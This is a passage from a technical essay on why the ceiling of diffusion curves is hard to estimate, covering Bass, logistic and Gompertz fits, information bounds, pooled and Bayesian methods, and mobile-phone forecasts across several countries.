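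| Years later | Users, ceiling of 100 | Users, ceiling of 300 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 6% |
| 3 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 11% |
| 4 | 28.0 | 33.4 | 19% |
| 6 | 51.4 | 76.2 | 48% |

After a year, a counting error of 2 per cent can hide the gap between the two curves. The gap reaches 19 per cent only in year 4, when the smaller market has passed a quarter of its ceiling. Telling the curves apart would be harder in practice, because a forecaster would not know that both growth rates are 0.5. A curve with a ceiling of 300 and a growth rate of 0.45 also starts at 5 users, and it stays within 4 per cent of the curve with a ceiling of 100 for the first four years. By year 8 it has 115 users, while the curve with the lower ceiling has 74.

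A logistic curve that passes exactly through the smaller market's counts for years 0, 2 and 4 has the correct ceiling of 100. If the last count is 5 per cent too low, the estimated ceiling is 69, and if it is 5 per cent too high, the estimate is 177. If it is 12 per cent too high, growth shows no slowing and no ceiling can be fitted.

The same problem arises outside markets. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers experiments in which a researcher can temporarily raise or lower the ceiling of a growing population. Doing this early helps less than doing it later, because the ceiling has little effect on early growth.

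### Estimates that drift as data arrive

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien tried to explain three patterns that researchers had noticed when fitting the Bass model to longer and longer series. The estimated ceiling is often close to the last recorded total, q tends to fall as later years are added, and q tends to fall as the estimated ceiling rises. The opening example suggests why q falls as the ceiling rises, since a ceiling of 300 with a growth rate of 0.45 gave nearly the same counts as a ceiling of 100 with a rate of 0.5.

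For twelve real innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent, q fell by about 10 per cent and p rose by about 15 per cent. If this pattern held while the number of adopters doubled, the ceiling would rise by about 43 per cent and q would fall by more than half. An analyst could easily mistake that fall for a sign that word of mouth was weakening.

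To test whether estimates for real innovations drift because the Bass model is wrong or because the estimation method is at fault, Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial sales from the model, added random noise, and fitted the model by nonlinear least squares to series of different lengths. The estimates drifted by about as much as those for real innovations, even though the model was correct by construction. They were also biased, meaning wrong on average. The bias depended on the amount of noise, the number of observations and how far the series stopped short of the ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could put the ceiling 20 per cent too low, p 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high.

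These errors partly offset each other. If all three applied to the earlier example with p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 1,000, the estimates would be 0.024, 0.494 and 800. Sales on the biased curve would peak at 109 a year after 5.8 years, compared with 111 a year after 6.2 years on the true curve. So a forecast of the peak can be nearly right even when the estimate of lifetime sales is a fifth too low.

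Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the drift in the estimates to ill-conditioning, which means the data vary too little to determine all the model's parameters, so very different combinations fit about equally well. They list other possible reasons for a rising ceiling, including population growth, falling prices and differences among buyers. Adding parameters to allow for such factors made the estimates for six innovations drift more, as would be expected from ill-conditioning, since the same few observations then have to determine more unknowns.

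The bias also affects forecasts that borrow q from older products. Published averages such as 0.38 combine complete series with truncated ones, and the truncated ones probably raise the average.

### When the true curve is lopsided

The ceiling does not always drift upwards. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, used a model that allows more varied shapes than Bass's:

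F = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

With α = 1, b = p + q and β = q/p, this is the Bass curve. Other values of α skew the curve. The formula comes from assuming that people differ in their propensity to buy, and α reflects this variation.

They generated artificial data from this model with different skews, speeds, noise levels and ratios of q to p, and fitted the Bass model to longer and longer series. When sales had a longer tail after the peak than a Bass curve does, adding data lowered the estimates of the ceiling and p and raised that of q. When sales were skewed the other way, adding data raised the estimates of the ceiling and p and lowered that of q, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Both patterns also appeared in twelve real series.

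A forecaster who sees only the early part of a curve cannot tell which way it is skewed. The oxygen furnace replaced the open hearth quickly at first and then slowly, which gives a long tail. A Bass curve fitted early to such data may overestimate the ceiling. Contacts between buyers can also skew a curve. In *A Generalized Bass Model for Product Growth in Networks* (2016), each person is influenced by only a few contacts rather than by all adopters. This makes adoption slower than in the Bass model and the curve asymmetric, so a fitted Bass curve would give a misleading market potential.

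Bemmaor and Lee found that fitting the more flexible curve often led to more drift than fitting the Bass model, even when the flexible curve had generated the data. On the real series, it forecast better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods. Estimating the ceiling means forecasting the most distant period, so better one-period forecasts are weak evidence that the flexible curve estimates the ceiling well.

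### Buyers who arrive at random

Van den Bulte and Lilien tested one estimation method, so a better one might have found the ceiling sooner. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, calculated how much data any unbiased method needs. They first showed that without noise, any stretch of a Bass curve, however short, determines all its parameters. They then added only the unavoidable noise, which is the randomness in when each person buys.

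Their notation swaps two letters of the Bass model. N is the ceiling, and m is the number of people who have bought so far. As in Mansfield's stochastic model, people adopt one at a time after random waits. When i people have bought, purchases arrive at an average rate of

λ = (a + qi)(1 − i/N)

Here a = pN is the rate of purchases at launch, before there is anyone to imitate. The formula is Bass's formula for yearly sales, rearranged so that, if a is known, the ceiling appears only in the last bracket. Each wait follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, so its standard deviation is also 1/λ.

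When 1 per cent of the market has bought, the bracket is 0.99, and the waits are about 1 per cent longer than they would be in an unlimited market. This small delay is all the evidence there is about the ceiling. Because single waits are so irregular, an average of m waits is typically off by 1/√m of its value, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 waits. The delay, roughly m/N, is as large as this error when m^(3/2) = N, or

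m = N^(2/3)

In a market of a million people, that is 10,000 buyers.

Baek and colleagues derive this from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the observed data changes when an unknown parameter changes. (Formally, it is the average squared derivative of the log-likelihood.) If a slightly different ceiling would make the recorded purchase dates much less probable, the data contain a lot of information about the ceiling. The calculation has four steps:

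1. One wait contains 1/λ² of information about the rate λ.
2. Multiplying by the square of dλ/dN turns this into information about the ceiling, i²/[N²(N − i)²]. Both a and q cancel out.
3. Early in the diffusion N − i is close to N, so the information in one wait is about i²/N⁴.
4. The waits are independent, so their information adds up. The squares of the numbers from 1 to m sum to about m³/3, which makes the total m³/(3N⁴).

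The information therefore grows as m³/N⁴. Twice as many buyers give eight times as much information, because later waits are more informative than early ones as well as more numerous. By a theorem called the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimator cannot be smaller than one divided by the information. Its standard error, as a share of the ceiling, is therefore at least √3 × N/m^(3/2). For a market of a million, the exact sum gives these minimum errors:

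| Buyers so far | Share of the market | Smallest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 55 times the ceiling |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.7 times the ceiling |
| 40,000 | 4% | 21% of the ceiling |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% of the ceiling |

With N^(2/3) buyers, a forecaster can barely begin to estimate the ceiling. Reducing the standard error to about 20 per cent requires four times as many buyers. In a smaller market, a larger share of the eventual buyers must have bought for the same precision. In the town where 8,000 households eventually get a dishwasher, N^(2/3) is 400 households, or 5 per cent of the ceiling, and a standard error of 20 per cent requires about 1,500, or 19 per cent.

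The calculation assumes that the forecaster already knows a and q. A forecaster who must also estimate them can only do worse. The ceiling is still the main difficulty, because estimating q always takes fewer buyers than estimating the ceiling. Others had blamed the estimation methods for the unstable estimates of the ceiling and tried to correct them. Baek and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the data, so no correction of an unbiased method can remove it.

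### From buyers to years

If adoption depends on imitation alone and starts with one buyer, the number of buyers at first grows exponentially at rate q. It takes about ln(N^(2/3))/q years to reach N^(2/3) buyers and about ln(N)/q years to reach the peak of new adoption. Since ln(N^(2/3)) is two-thirds of ln(N), the forecaster has to wait until about two-thirds of the way to the peak.

Buyers who adopt without imitating others shorten the wait. The table uses the Bass curve for a million people with q = 0.38.

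| Coefficient of innovation, p | Years to 10,000 buyers | Years to peak sales | Share of the time to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5% |
| q/100 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 15% |
| q/1,000 | 6.3 | 18.2 | 35% |
| q/10,000 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 50% |
| 0, starting with one buyer | 24.3 | 36.4 | 67% |

The two-thirds rule therefore applies to products and information that spread almost entirely by word of mouth. For all eleven of Bass's durables, p was more than a hundredth of q, so they would have reached N^(2/3) buyers long before the peak. By this standard, their ceilings should have been fairly easy to estimate.

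Recessions and price cuts make real sales much noisier than the model assumes. When 1 per cent of the market has bought, the ceiling lowers sales by only 1 per cent, whereas a recession can easily lower them by 5 per cent. A larger market reduces the noise from individual purchases but not the noise from recessions. For household durables, Van den Bulte and Lilien's simulations are a better guide than the theoretical bound, which gives the earliest date at which the ceiling could be estimated under ideal conditions.

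### Amazon reviews and influenza seasons

Baek and colleagues also tested the bound on real data. For the Amazon data, they randomly chose 100 electronics products with more than four years of reviews and over 100 reviews by the fourth year, and used the weekly number of reviews as a proxy for sales. They fitted the Bass model by maximum likelihood to the early part of each series and compared the estimated ceiling with the estimate from the whole series.

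The errors were larger than the theoretical minimum, as expected, and once they were small, they shrank at about the predicted rate as reviews accumulated. This supports the formula N²/m³ for the squared error, but the theory does not specify the constant in front of it, so the test is weaker evidence of how large the errors should be. The "true" ceiling was itself a fitted value, and the sample excluded products with very few reviews.

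For influenza they used the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β, which corresponds to q, and recover at a rate γ. The Bass model is the special case in which nobody recovers. The bound on the ceiling is the same, and the forecaster again has to wait until at least about two-thirds of the way to the peak, this time for any values of β and γ.

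The ceiling of an epidemic is hard to find even though the population of the region is known, because many infected people never see a doctor. If doctors record one infection in ten, the recorded cases follow an SIR curve for a population a tenth of the real size. Nobody knows the recorded fraction, so the forecaster has to estimate this effective population.

The data were weekly visits to doctors for influenza-like illness in ten American regions between 2010 and 2019, which gave 100 regional seasons. Half of these seasons peaked within 20 weeks. The forecasters tried to predict the largest number of people who would be ill at once. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts were still more than 50 per cent off. At the peak, about 40 per cent were still that far off, and the errors did not drop sharply until then.

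They repeated the forecasts with the effective population fixed at the value estimated from the complete season, leaving only β unknown. Almost 90 per cent of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were now within 50 per cent of the actual peak. No real forecaster could have had this value, but the improvement shows how much of the error came from not knowing the ceiling. The database did not record recoveries, so Baek and colleagues had to simulate them with the model, which may have improved its fit to the data.

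Under this bound, forecasters can predict the ceiling earlier only by using information from outside the curve or by accepting a biased estimator whose bias comes from relevant knowledge. In practice the two are usually equivalent.

### Ceilings from surveys and similar products

Lilien and colleagues note that by the time a firm has enough sales data to estimate the Bass model well, it has already made its critical investment decisions. Some research therefore does not estimate the ceiling. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning under the Bass Model* (2021), for example, describes how a seller can learn p and q while setting prices, but assumes the market size is known.

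DirecTV, an American satellite television service, commissioned a five-year forecast in 1992, two years before its launch, which Bass and colleagues (2001) describe in *DIRECTV*. They derived the parameters partly from potential customers' stated intentions and partly by analogy. The analogies were the histories of similar services, according to the University of Notre Dame's *The Bass Model In Action*. Bass and colleagues judged the forecast "quite good" when they compared it with subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

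A DirecTV executive told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the company still expected 10 million subscribers by the turn of the century. On 1 January 2000, about 12 million American households subscribed to satellite television, 70 per cent of them to DirecTV (Via Satellite, 2000). That is about 8.4 million, 16 per cent below the target. The target may have differed from the 1992 forecast, so these figures give only a rough idea of how that forecast turned out.

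Either way, the forecast was a success for one made without any sales data. But this was only a weak test of the ceiling, because after five and a half years satellite television had reached only 12 per cent of households with a television. Early sales in the Bass model depend mainly on p multiplied by the ceiling and on q − p, so a ceiling twice as high with a p half as large would have given almost the same subscriptions for the first few years. This is also a single case, reported by the people who made the forecast.

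Some survey forecasts cannot be checked. In 1980 the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders about solar batteries and used the answers to choose p and q. It concluded that the technology was not yet good enough to spread by word of mouth, and postponed its widespread introduction. The decision may have been right, but it also prevented the sales that could have tested the forecast.

Analogies are easier to use than surveys. Michelfelder and Morrin report in *Predicting Sales and Revenues for New Ventures with Diffusion Models* that analogies are often more accurate than curves fitted to the first three or four periods of sales. They add that p and q are fairly constant within an industry, so a maker of kitchen appliances might do well to use values from other kitchen appliances.

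When p and q are averages across industries, the predicted peak depends heavily on the source of those averages. Michelfelder and Morrin cite average values of 0.0063 for p and 0.4282 for q, from a study by Jae Pae and Donald Lehmann. These values put the peak at 9.7 years, compared with 6.2 years for the averages of 0.03 and 0.38 that other forecasters use.

Neither set of values helps to estimate the ceiling. Michelfelder and Morrin ask the company to estimate the total number of adopters, and any error in this figure changes the whole forecast in proportion. The success bias of analogies is a further problem, since Michelfelder and Morrin cite estimates that between 33 and 60 per cent or more of new products fail. A company that ignores this and forecasts 100,000 buyers for each of ten products could easily sell to only half of the million buyers it expected.

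### Borrowing from many products at once

Choosing one analogue is risky because nobody knows in advance which older product the new one will resemble. In *New Models from Old* (1990), Peter Lenk and Ambar Rao instead used the sales of many dissimilar products. Their method, hierarchical Bayes, has two layers of probability distributions. The first describes how the Bass model's parameters vary from product to product, and the second describes the uncertainty about that variation, which is large if the forecaster has data on only a few products.

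Before launch, the forecast is the average over this variation. Bayesian updating then revises it as sales figures come in. Lenk and Rao contrast this method with others, which either use Bass's linear regression or give reasonable forecasts only after the inflection point.

A simple calculation shows how the updating works. Suppose that older products suggest a ceiling of 40 per cent of households, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The new product's first sales suggest 70 per cent, with a standard error of 30 points. If both errors are normally distributed, each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, here 1/100 and 1/900. The older products therefore count nine times as much, and the combined estimate is

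(9 × 40 + 1 × 70)/10 = 43 per cent

Some years later, the estimate from sales is 60 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points. It now has a weight of 1/25, four times that of the estimate from older products, so the combined estimate is (40 + 4 × 60)/5 = 56 per cent.

The method gives poor early forecasts for unusual products. If a new product will reach 80 per cent of households, the first forecast misses by 37 points, whereas a forecast from its sales alone would miss by 10. The method does better over many launches, as long as the older products are a fair sample of future ones. If the older products all succeeded, its forecasts have the same success bias as ordinary analogies.

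Pooling can also recover information that no single series contains. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2025) tests this on simulated growth curves, each with two growth rates that cannot be identified from one series. Five series were also too few to identify the average growth rates, but the estimates came close to the true values with 50 series and especially with 200. A new product's growth rates can still be far from these averages.

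### Regions further along the curve

When a technology or disease reaches different places at different times, forecasters can use data from the early places to estimate the ceiling for the late ones. Baek and colleagues used this approach to forecast COVID-19 infections in the United States in spring 2020. They divided each state into regions, typically seven, and selected those where new daily infections had fallen to a set fraction of their highest level. These regions had passed their peak, so the researchers could estimate their effective populations fairly reliably.

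They then related the effective population to features of the region, such as age, family size, poverty and chronic illness, and used this relation to predict the effective population of regions that had not peaked. Finally, they estimated the infection rate in all regions, allowing it to depend on how many people stayed at home.

They compared the two-stage method with two alternatives. One fitted each region's own data by maximum likelihood, and the other used effective populations, or ceilings, learned from later data that would not be available when forecasting. Each method forecast total infections by 21 May and the highest number of daily infections. Forecasts using the later ceilings had low errors from the start, while the maximum-likelihood fits were poor until shortly before the target date. The two-stage method did much better than the maximum-likelihood fits when the target date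 was far away and about equally well near the end. The team also used it to produce one of the first county-level forecasts for the United States.

The comparison included only regions that had peaked by 21 May, so it does not show how well the method worked where the epidemic was still growing. The paper's other comparison, with a forecasting model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, was not like for like because it set errors in infections for one model against errors in deaths for the other.

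The same idea would have helped with hybrid corn, because Iowa's ceiling of 100 per cent was a better forecast for Alabama than the 80 per cent Griliches chose. But he had good reasons at the time to think the South was different. A forecaster who borrows a ceiling has to judge which differences between regions will last, and cannot tell this from the late region's curve until adoption there is well advanced.

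### Error tables for logistic fits

If a forecaster does fit the ceiling to the data, the estimate should come with a margin of error. Modis writes in *Forecasting* (2020), a joint survey of forecasting methods, that forecasters usually give none for S-curves because there is no theory for calculating one. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis therefore obtained margins by simulation.

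They generated artificial data from logistic curves with known parameters, added random errors and fitted a logistic curve to each set, about 35,000 times. The fits minimized χ², the sum of the squared gaps between data and curve, with each gap first divided by the expected error of its data point. The spread of the fitted values around the true ones gave the margins, which their tables list for the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. To use the tables, a forecaster needs to know how much of the curve the data cover, the error of each data point and the required confidence level.

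As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The margins shrink quickly later on, as two applications show:

| Series | Part of the curve covered | Margin for the ceiling | Midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy consumption to 2020 | 62% | ±14% | 2005, ±6 years | 90% |
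| US crude oil by the standard method, cumulative | 85% | ±2.8% | June 1976, ±3 months | 95% |

The energy figures come from the same Modis forecast as the fuel-mix totals, and the oil figures come from his *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024).

These margins are useful as a minimum. They cover random errors in the data but not the choice of model, because every simulated series was logistic. Modis noticed that the energy data could also be read as two or three successive smaller logistic curves, but he fitted a single curve because he expected it to give more reliable long-term forecasts. Fitting several curves would probably give a different ceiling, and the ±14 per cent does not allow for that. The oil series leaves out production by newer methods, so its narrow margin applies to only part of American output. The series is also cumulative, and neighbouring totals share their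 errors, so the true margin is probably wider than ±2.8 per cent.

The tables are also circular, because the forecaster can't look up the error of the ceiling without knowing how much of the curve is complete, which depends on the ceiling. If the latest value is 62 and the fitted ceiling is 100, the data appear to cover 62 per cent of the curve. If the true ceiling is 150, they cover only 41 per cent, and the margin should have been much wider. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) has the same difficulty. It measures progress by dividing the fitted final number of infections by the latest count, and finds from finished epidemics in Chinese regions that the error depends on the position along the curve. It also notes that the ratio locates an epidemic only "if the fitted curve is well established".

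Logistic fits tend to underestimate the ceiling, especially when the data are noisy, as Modis also warns. The true ceiling is then more likely to be above the estimate than below it, which a symmetric margin such as ±14 per cent does not show.

Pearl and Reed's first forecast of the American population nearly meets the conditions of the rule of thumb, since their data ended at 47 per cent of the fitted ceiling. A margin of 20 per cent would have put the ceiling between 158 and 237 million, well below the 2010 population.

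## Mobile telephones: choosing between curves

The error margins of Debecker and Modis leave out the error that comes from choosing the wrong curve. Mobile telephones are a good case for studying this error because many countries adopted them within a few years of one another, and researchers fitted several kinds of curve to the national counts.

### The Gompertz curve

The logistic's main rival in this work is the Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human mortality:

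F = K·exp(−b·e^(−ct))

K is again the ceiling, c sets the speed and b the date. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/F) dF/dt = c·ln(K/F)

As adoption rises from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate of a Gompertz curve halves, from 4.6c to 2.3c, while that of a logistic curve falls only from 0.99k to 0.90k.

On a Gompertz curve, the number of new users per year is cF·ln(K/F). Its derivative with respect to F is c[ln(K/F) − 1], which is zero when K/F equals e, or 2.718. Growth therefore peaks at 37 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 50 per cent on a logistic curve. The Gompertz curve takes 3.08/c years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, and nearly three-quarters of that time comes after the peak.

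This asymmetry gives the Gompertz curve a higher forecast. If yearly growth peaks when a country has 5 million subscribers, the logistic ceiling is 10 million and the Gompertz ceiling 13.6 million. Before the peak, the two estimates can differ much more, as Greek data show. *Diffusion models of mobile telephony in Greece* (Michalakelis, Varoutas and Sphicopoulos, 2008) collects the operators' yearly totals from 1994 to September 2005.

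Three equally spaced counts are enough to calculate a ceiling. On a logistic curve, 1/F closes a fixed fraction of its gap to 1/K in every period, and on a Gompertz curve ln F closes its gap to ln K in the same way. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the three reciprocals or the three logarithms, the value they approach is

(u₀u₂ − u₁²)/(u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

The table applies this to the Greek counts. Greece had about 11 million inhabitants.

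| Counts used | Last count (millions) | Logistic ceiling (millions) | Gompertz ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, 1998, 2000 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 268 |
| 1997, 1999, 2001 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| 1998, 2000, 2002 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| 1999, 2001, 2003 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

In 2000 the logistic ceiling for mobile subscriptions in Greece looked sensible, while the Gompertz ceiling was about 24 times the population. A year later the logistic ceiling had dropped to 10.0 million, which Greece passed in 2003. By September 2005 Greece had 12.0 million subscriptions, more than any of the last three logistic ceilings, and was still adding some.

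The percentage growth rate falls from the start on a Gompertz curve, so a fall is weak evidence that the ceiling is near, whereas on a logistic curve it is strong evidence. A forecaster who doesn't know which curve is right can't tell how much growth remains.

### Which curve won

Michalakelis and colleagues fitted eight versions of the logistic, Gompertz and Bass models to the Greek series, leaving out the last one, two or three years and forecasting them. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value for four of the eight. The flexible logistic has two extra parameters, so the position of its inflection point can be fitted to the data.

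| Years left out | Logistic | Gompertz | Bass | Flexible logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 7.9% |

The Gompertz curve forecast best each time, but it had fitted the earlier years worse than the logistic, with average errors of 23 to 25 per cent against 8 to 9 per cent. The Gompertz fit to the whole series shows why. It gives roughly 2,000 subscribers for 1994, when there were 167,000, which counts as an error of nearly 100 per cent but hardly affects a forecast for 2005. Choosing a curve by its average percentage error would therefore have ruled out the Gompertz.

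A test on three years in one country is weak evidence, and this one was easy because growth had already slowed. Fitted to all twelve observations, both the logistic and the Gompertz curve give 1.04 subscriptions per person in 2004, which is exactly right. For 2010, the logistic gives 1.11 and the Gompertz gives 1.21.

The choice of curve matters more for a younger technology. Jha and Saha (2018), in *Diffusion and Forecast of Mobile Service Generations*, fitted three curves by nonlinear least squares to quarterly subscriptions in the four largest European economies. Operators there had been selling 4G, the fourth generation of mobile networks, for only four to six years. The table shows the estimated 4G ceilings in millions.

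| Country | Subscriptions, September 2016 | Logistic | Bass | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 28.7 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 44.7 |
| Germany | 30.2 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 48.8 |
| Italy | 17.9 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 29.2 |
| United Kingdom | 44.4 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 56.1 |

All twelve fits account for at least 99.7 per cent of the variation, but the Gompertz ceiling is between 21 and 45 per cent above the logistic one. The Gompertz curve fits most closely in France and Britain, the Bass curve in Germany and the logistic curve, narrowly, in Italy.

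Jha and Saha also tested the forecasts and published the results for France. For 4G, the Bass and logistic models missed by 3 to 4 per cent and the Gompertz model by more than 30 per cent, although it had fitted the French data best. For 2G, the Bass model fitted best by far but missed by 44 to 50 per cent, against 17 to 19 per cent for the Gompertz. The errors are almost the same whether the test period lasts 4 quarters or 15, which is odd for forecasts, so these figures probably deserve less weight than the Greek ones.

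A curve can fit the data closely and still give an impossible ceiling. The Bass model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in German 3G subscriptions, but its ceiling was 15.5 billion. Which curve fits best also depends on the country. *Modeling and Forecasting the Diffusion of Mobile Telephony in Albania and Turkey* finds that the Gompertz curve fits better in Albania and the logistic curve fits better in Turkey.

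### One line per person

Modellers can avoid an impossible ceiling by fixing it before they fit the curve. Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1996), in *Comparing Adoption Patterns*, first fitted the Bass model to mobile subscriptions in 57 countries, using data up to 1992. In almost 95 per cent of the fits, coefficients had the wrong sign or were not statistically significant. The estimated ceiling was 217 million for Morocco, which had fewer than 30 million people, and 14 million for the United States.

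They therefore set the ceiling independently of the curve fit. After interviews with industry managers, they defined it as the share of the population that could read, lived in a town and could afford basic telephone service. This gave 17 per cent for Portugal, which was about average, and less than 1 per cent for China, or a little over 5 million people. The American ceiling was about 180 million people.

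These ceilings were far more believable than one of 217 million for Morocco, but they were still much too low. The United States passed 180 million subscriptions by 2005, and China passed a billion in 2012. Dekimpe and colleagues had said that forecasts over several decades would need ceilings that rose with literacy, incomes and urban growth. Even so, a ceiling built this way could never exceed one line per person.

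Commercial forecasters made a similar mistake when mobile phones were already common. The Media Leader's *Global Country By Country Mobile Subscriber Forecasts* gives analysts' figures for 2002 to 2007, which show growth slowing as countries approach one subscription per person, or well before. The analysts expected the Czech Republic to go from 8.5 million subscribers in 2002 to 9.8 million in 2007, just under its population, and Bulgaria to go from 2.6 million to 4.9 million, about two-thirds of its population. Both countries had more subscriptions than people by 2007.

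Forecasters set ceilings for mobile phones too low because they counted people, while the data counted subscriptions. One line per person is a reasonable ceiling for the number of users, but many customers had one number for work and another for private calls, or a prepaid card alongside a contract. The Greek totals also included inactive accounts. By 2016 there were about 1.3 subscriptions per person in Germany and 1.4 in Britain and Italy. Colour television sales posed a similar problem because they included second sets and replacements.

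Jha and Saha made the same assumption again for 4G. Their long-range forecasts replaced the fitted ceilings with 82.6 million subscriptions for Germany, 65.6 million for Britain and 60.6 million for Italy, roughly one per inhabitant. The German figure is more than twice the fitted Bass ceiling.

Some models let the ceiling move. Radas (2005), in *Diffusion Models in Marketing*, describes one by Wagner Kamakura and Siva Balasubramanian in which

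ceiling = θ × population × price^β

Here θ is the final share of buyers at a price of 1, and β is negative. Greek mobile prices fell by about 54 per cent in three or four years. If β were −0.5, that alone would raise the ceiling by 47 per cent, since 0.46^(−0.5) = 1.47. The model explains a rising ceiling well, but forecasting with it also requires predicting prices. This may be why *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* concludes that a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is a hard benchmark to beat.

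### Contests between many curves

Comparisons across many series give a better idea of whether any curve should be the default. In 1993, Peg Young compared nine growth curves on series grouped by their characteristics and proposed using those characteristics to choose a curve before fitting any.

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam made a larger comparison, fitting 17 models to 25 telephone series from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data, forecast the next 10 or 11 years, and ranked the models by root-mean-square error and average percentage error. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a version of the logistic that starts from the latest observation did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the flexible logistic. Extra parameters help a curve fit past data, including chance variation, which the forecast then extends.

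Bewley and Griffiths (2003), in *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market*, objected that falling prices and competing services had shaped telephone demand, so that the 1995 data showed no clear S-curve. They studied compact discs instead because the price of CDs relative to other formats had changed little. They fitted 12 models to data from 12 countries for 1984–1990, 1984–1993 and 1984–1996. A version of the flexible logistic, which Bewley had helped to develop, received the most consistent support. Bewley and Griffiths also found that ceilings and forecasts were "extremely sensitive to model choice". Because they measured CDs as a share of all recordings sold, they considered a curve undesirable if it could level off above 100 per cent, unless the estimation ruled this out.

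The two contests produced opposite conclusions about flexible curves, probably largely because their data differed. The telephone forecasts had to cover the next ten years while prices were changing, and a simple curve can go wrong in fewer ways under those conditions.

In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam asked whether a forecaster can identify the right curve. They sorted 29 models into three classes by the timing of the inflection point and generated artificial data, so they knew which model was true. They judged the models by fit and by stability, meaning how little the estimates change as new data arrive. With these measures, the right class was easier to identify than the best model. Since several curves usually remain plausible, they combined the curves' forecasts, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models.

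The Greek ceilings show why averaging can work. With counts up to 2002, the logistic gives 10.8 million and the Gompertz 13.0 million. Their mean of 11.9 million is close to the 2005 total because the errors partly cancel. But with counts up to 2000, the mean is about 140 million because the worst estimate pulls it up. Averaging also does not correct a mistake that all the models share, such as assuming a limit of one line per person.

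Meade and Islam later collected 47 published series, and *Forecasting S-shaped diffusion processes via response modelling methodology* used them for another comparison of models. Their 2006 survey of 25 years of research, *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, still found that few questions had been finally resolved.

These comparisons did not test whether an S-curve was needed. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a general method that predicts a series from its own recent changes and forecast errors and has no ceiling, and found the simple ARIMA model preferable. A neural network did about as well as the other methods on established technologies, and on emerging ones its average percentage error was 18 per cent below that of the next best method. A method without a ceiling can do well over a few years, but it does not estimate where growth will end.

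### Borrowing from other countries

In 1989 Hubert Gatignon and colleagues proposed a way for countries with few observations of their own to borrow from others, which Langrené and colleagues summarize. Each country keeps its own ceiling, while p and q depend on national characteristics:

p = β₀ + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + … + error

The variables Z describe each country and its culture, and the coefficients β are estimated from all countries together. The model can then estimate p and q for a country without sales data from its characteristics alone.

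Dekimpe and colleagues estimated their model in stages for 184 countries. They fixed the ceiling, then took the first-year share of adopters directly from the data, which left only the growth rate to estimate. With at least one observation beyond the first year, 63 per cent of the growth rates were plausible and statistically significant, rising to over 95 per cent with seven or more. This is a great improvement on the unrestricted Bass fits. But plausible estimates can still give poor forecasts, and these all depended on ceilings that turned out to be too low.

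Islam and Meade, in *Pooling Multi-country Data*, report a different division of labour. Working with Denzil Fiebig, they had five or six observations per country on digital mobile phones in 16 countries. They used a Gompertz curve in yearly steps:

ln(Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁) = φ(ln m − ln Yₜ₋₁)

Y is the number of phones per 100 people, m is the ceiling, and φ is the speed, which is the same for all the countries. Once φ has been estimated from the pooled data, two counts are enough to calculate a country's ceiling. If Y rises from 2 to 5, the left side of the equation is ln 2.5 = 0.916. With φ = 0.3, ln m is ln 2 + 0.916/0.3 = 3.75, so m is 42. With φ = 0.4, m would be 20, and with φ = 0.25 it would be 78.

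In one version each country had its own ceiling (a fixed effect). In the other, the ceiling depended on income, connection charges, call charges and the size of the market at launch. The table compares the ceilings from both versions with the number of phones per 100 people in 1998 and with a rough figure for 2016, calculated from Jha and Saha's totals.

| Country | Ceiling, fixed effect | Ceiling from country data | Phones in 1998 | Subscriptions in 2016 |
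|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | about 105 |
| Germany | 5.1 | 11.9 | 16.6 | about 135 |
| Italy | 0.5 | 84.1 | 29.7 | about 140 |
| United Kingdom | 9.5 | 34.6 | 23.2 | about 135 |

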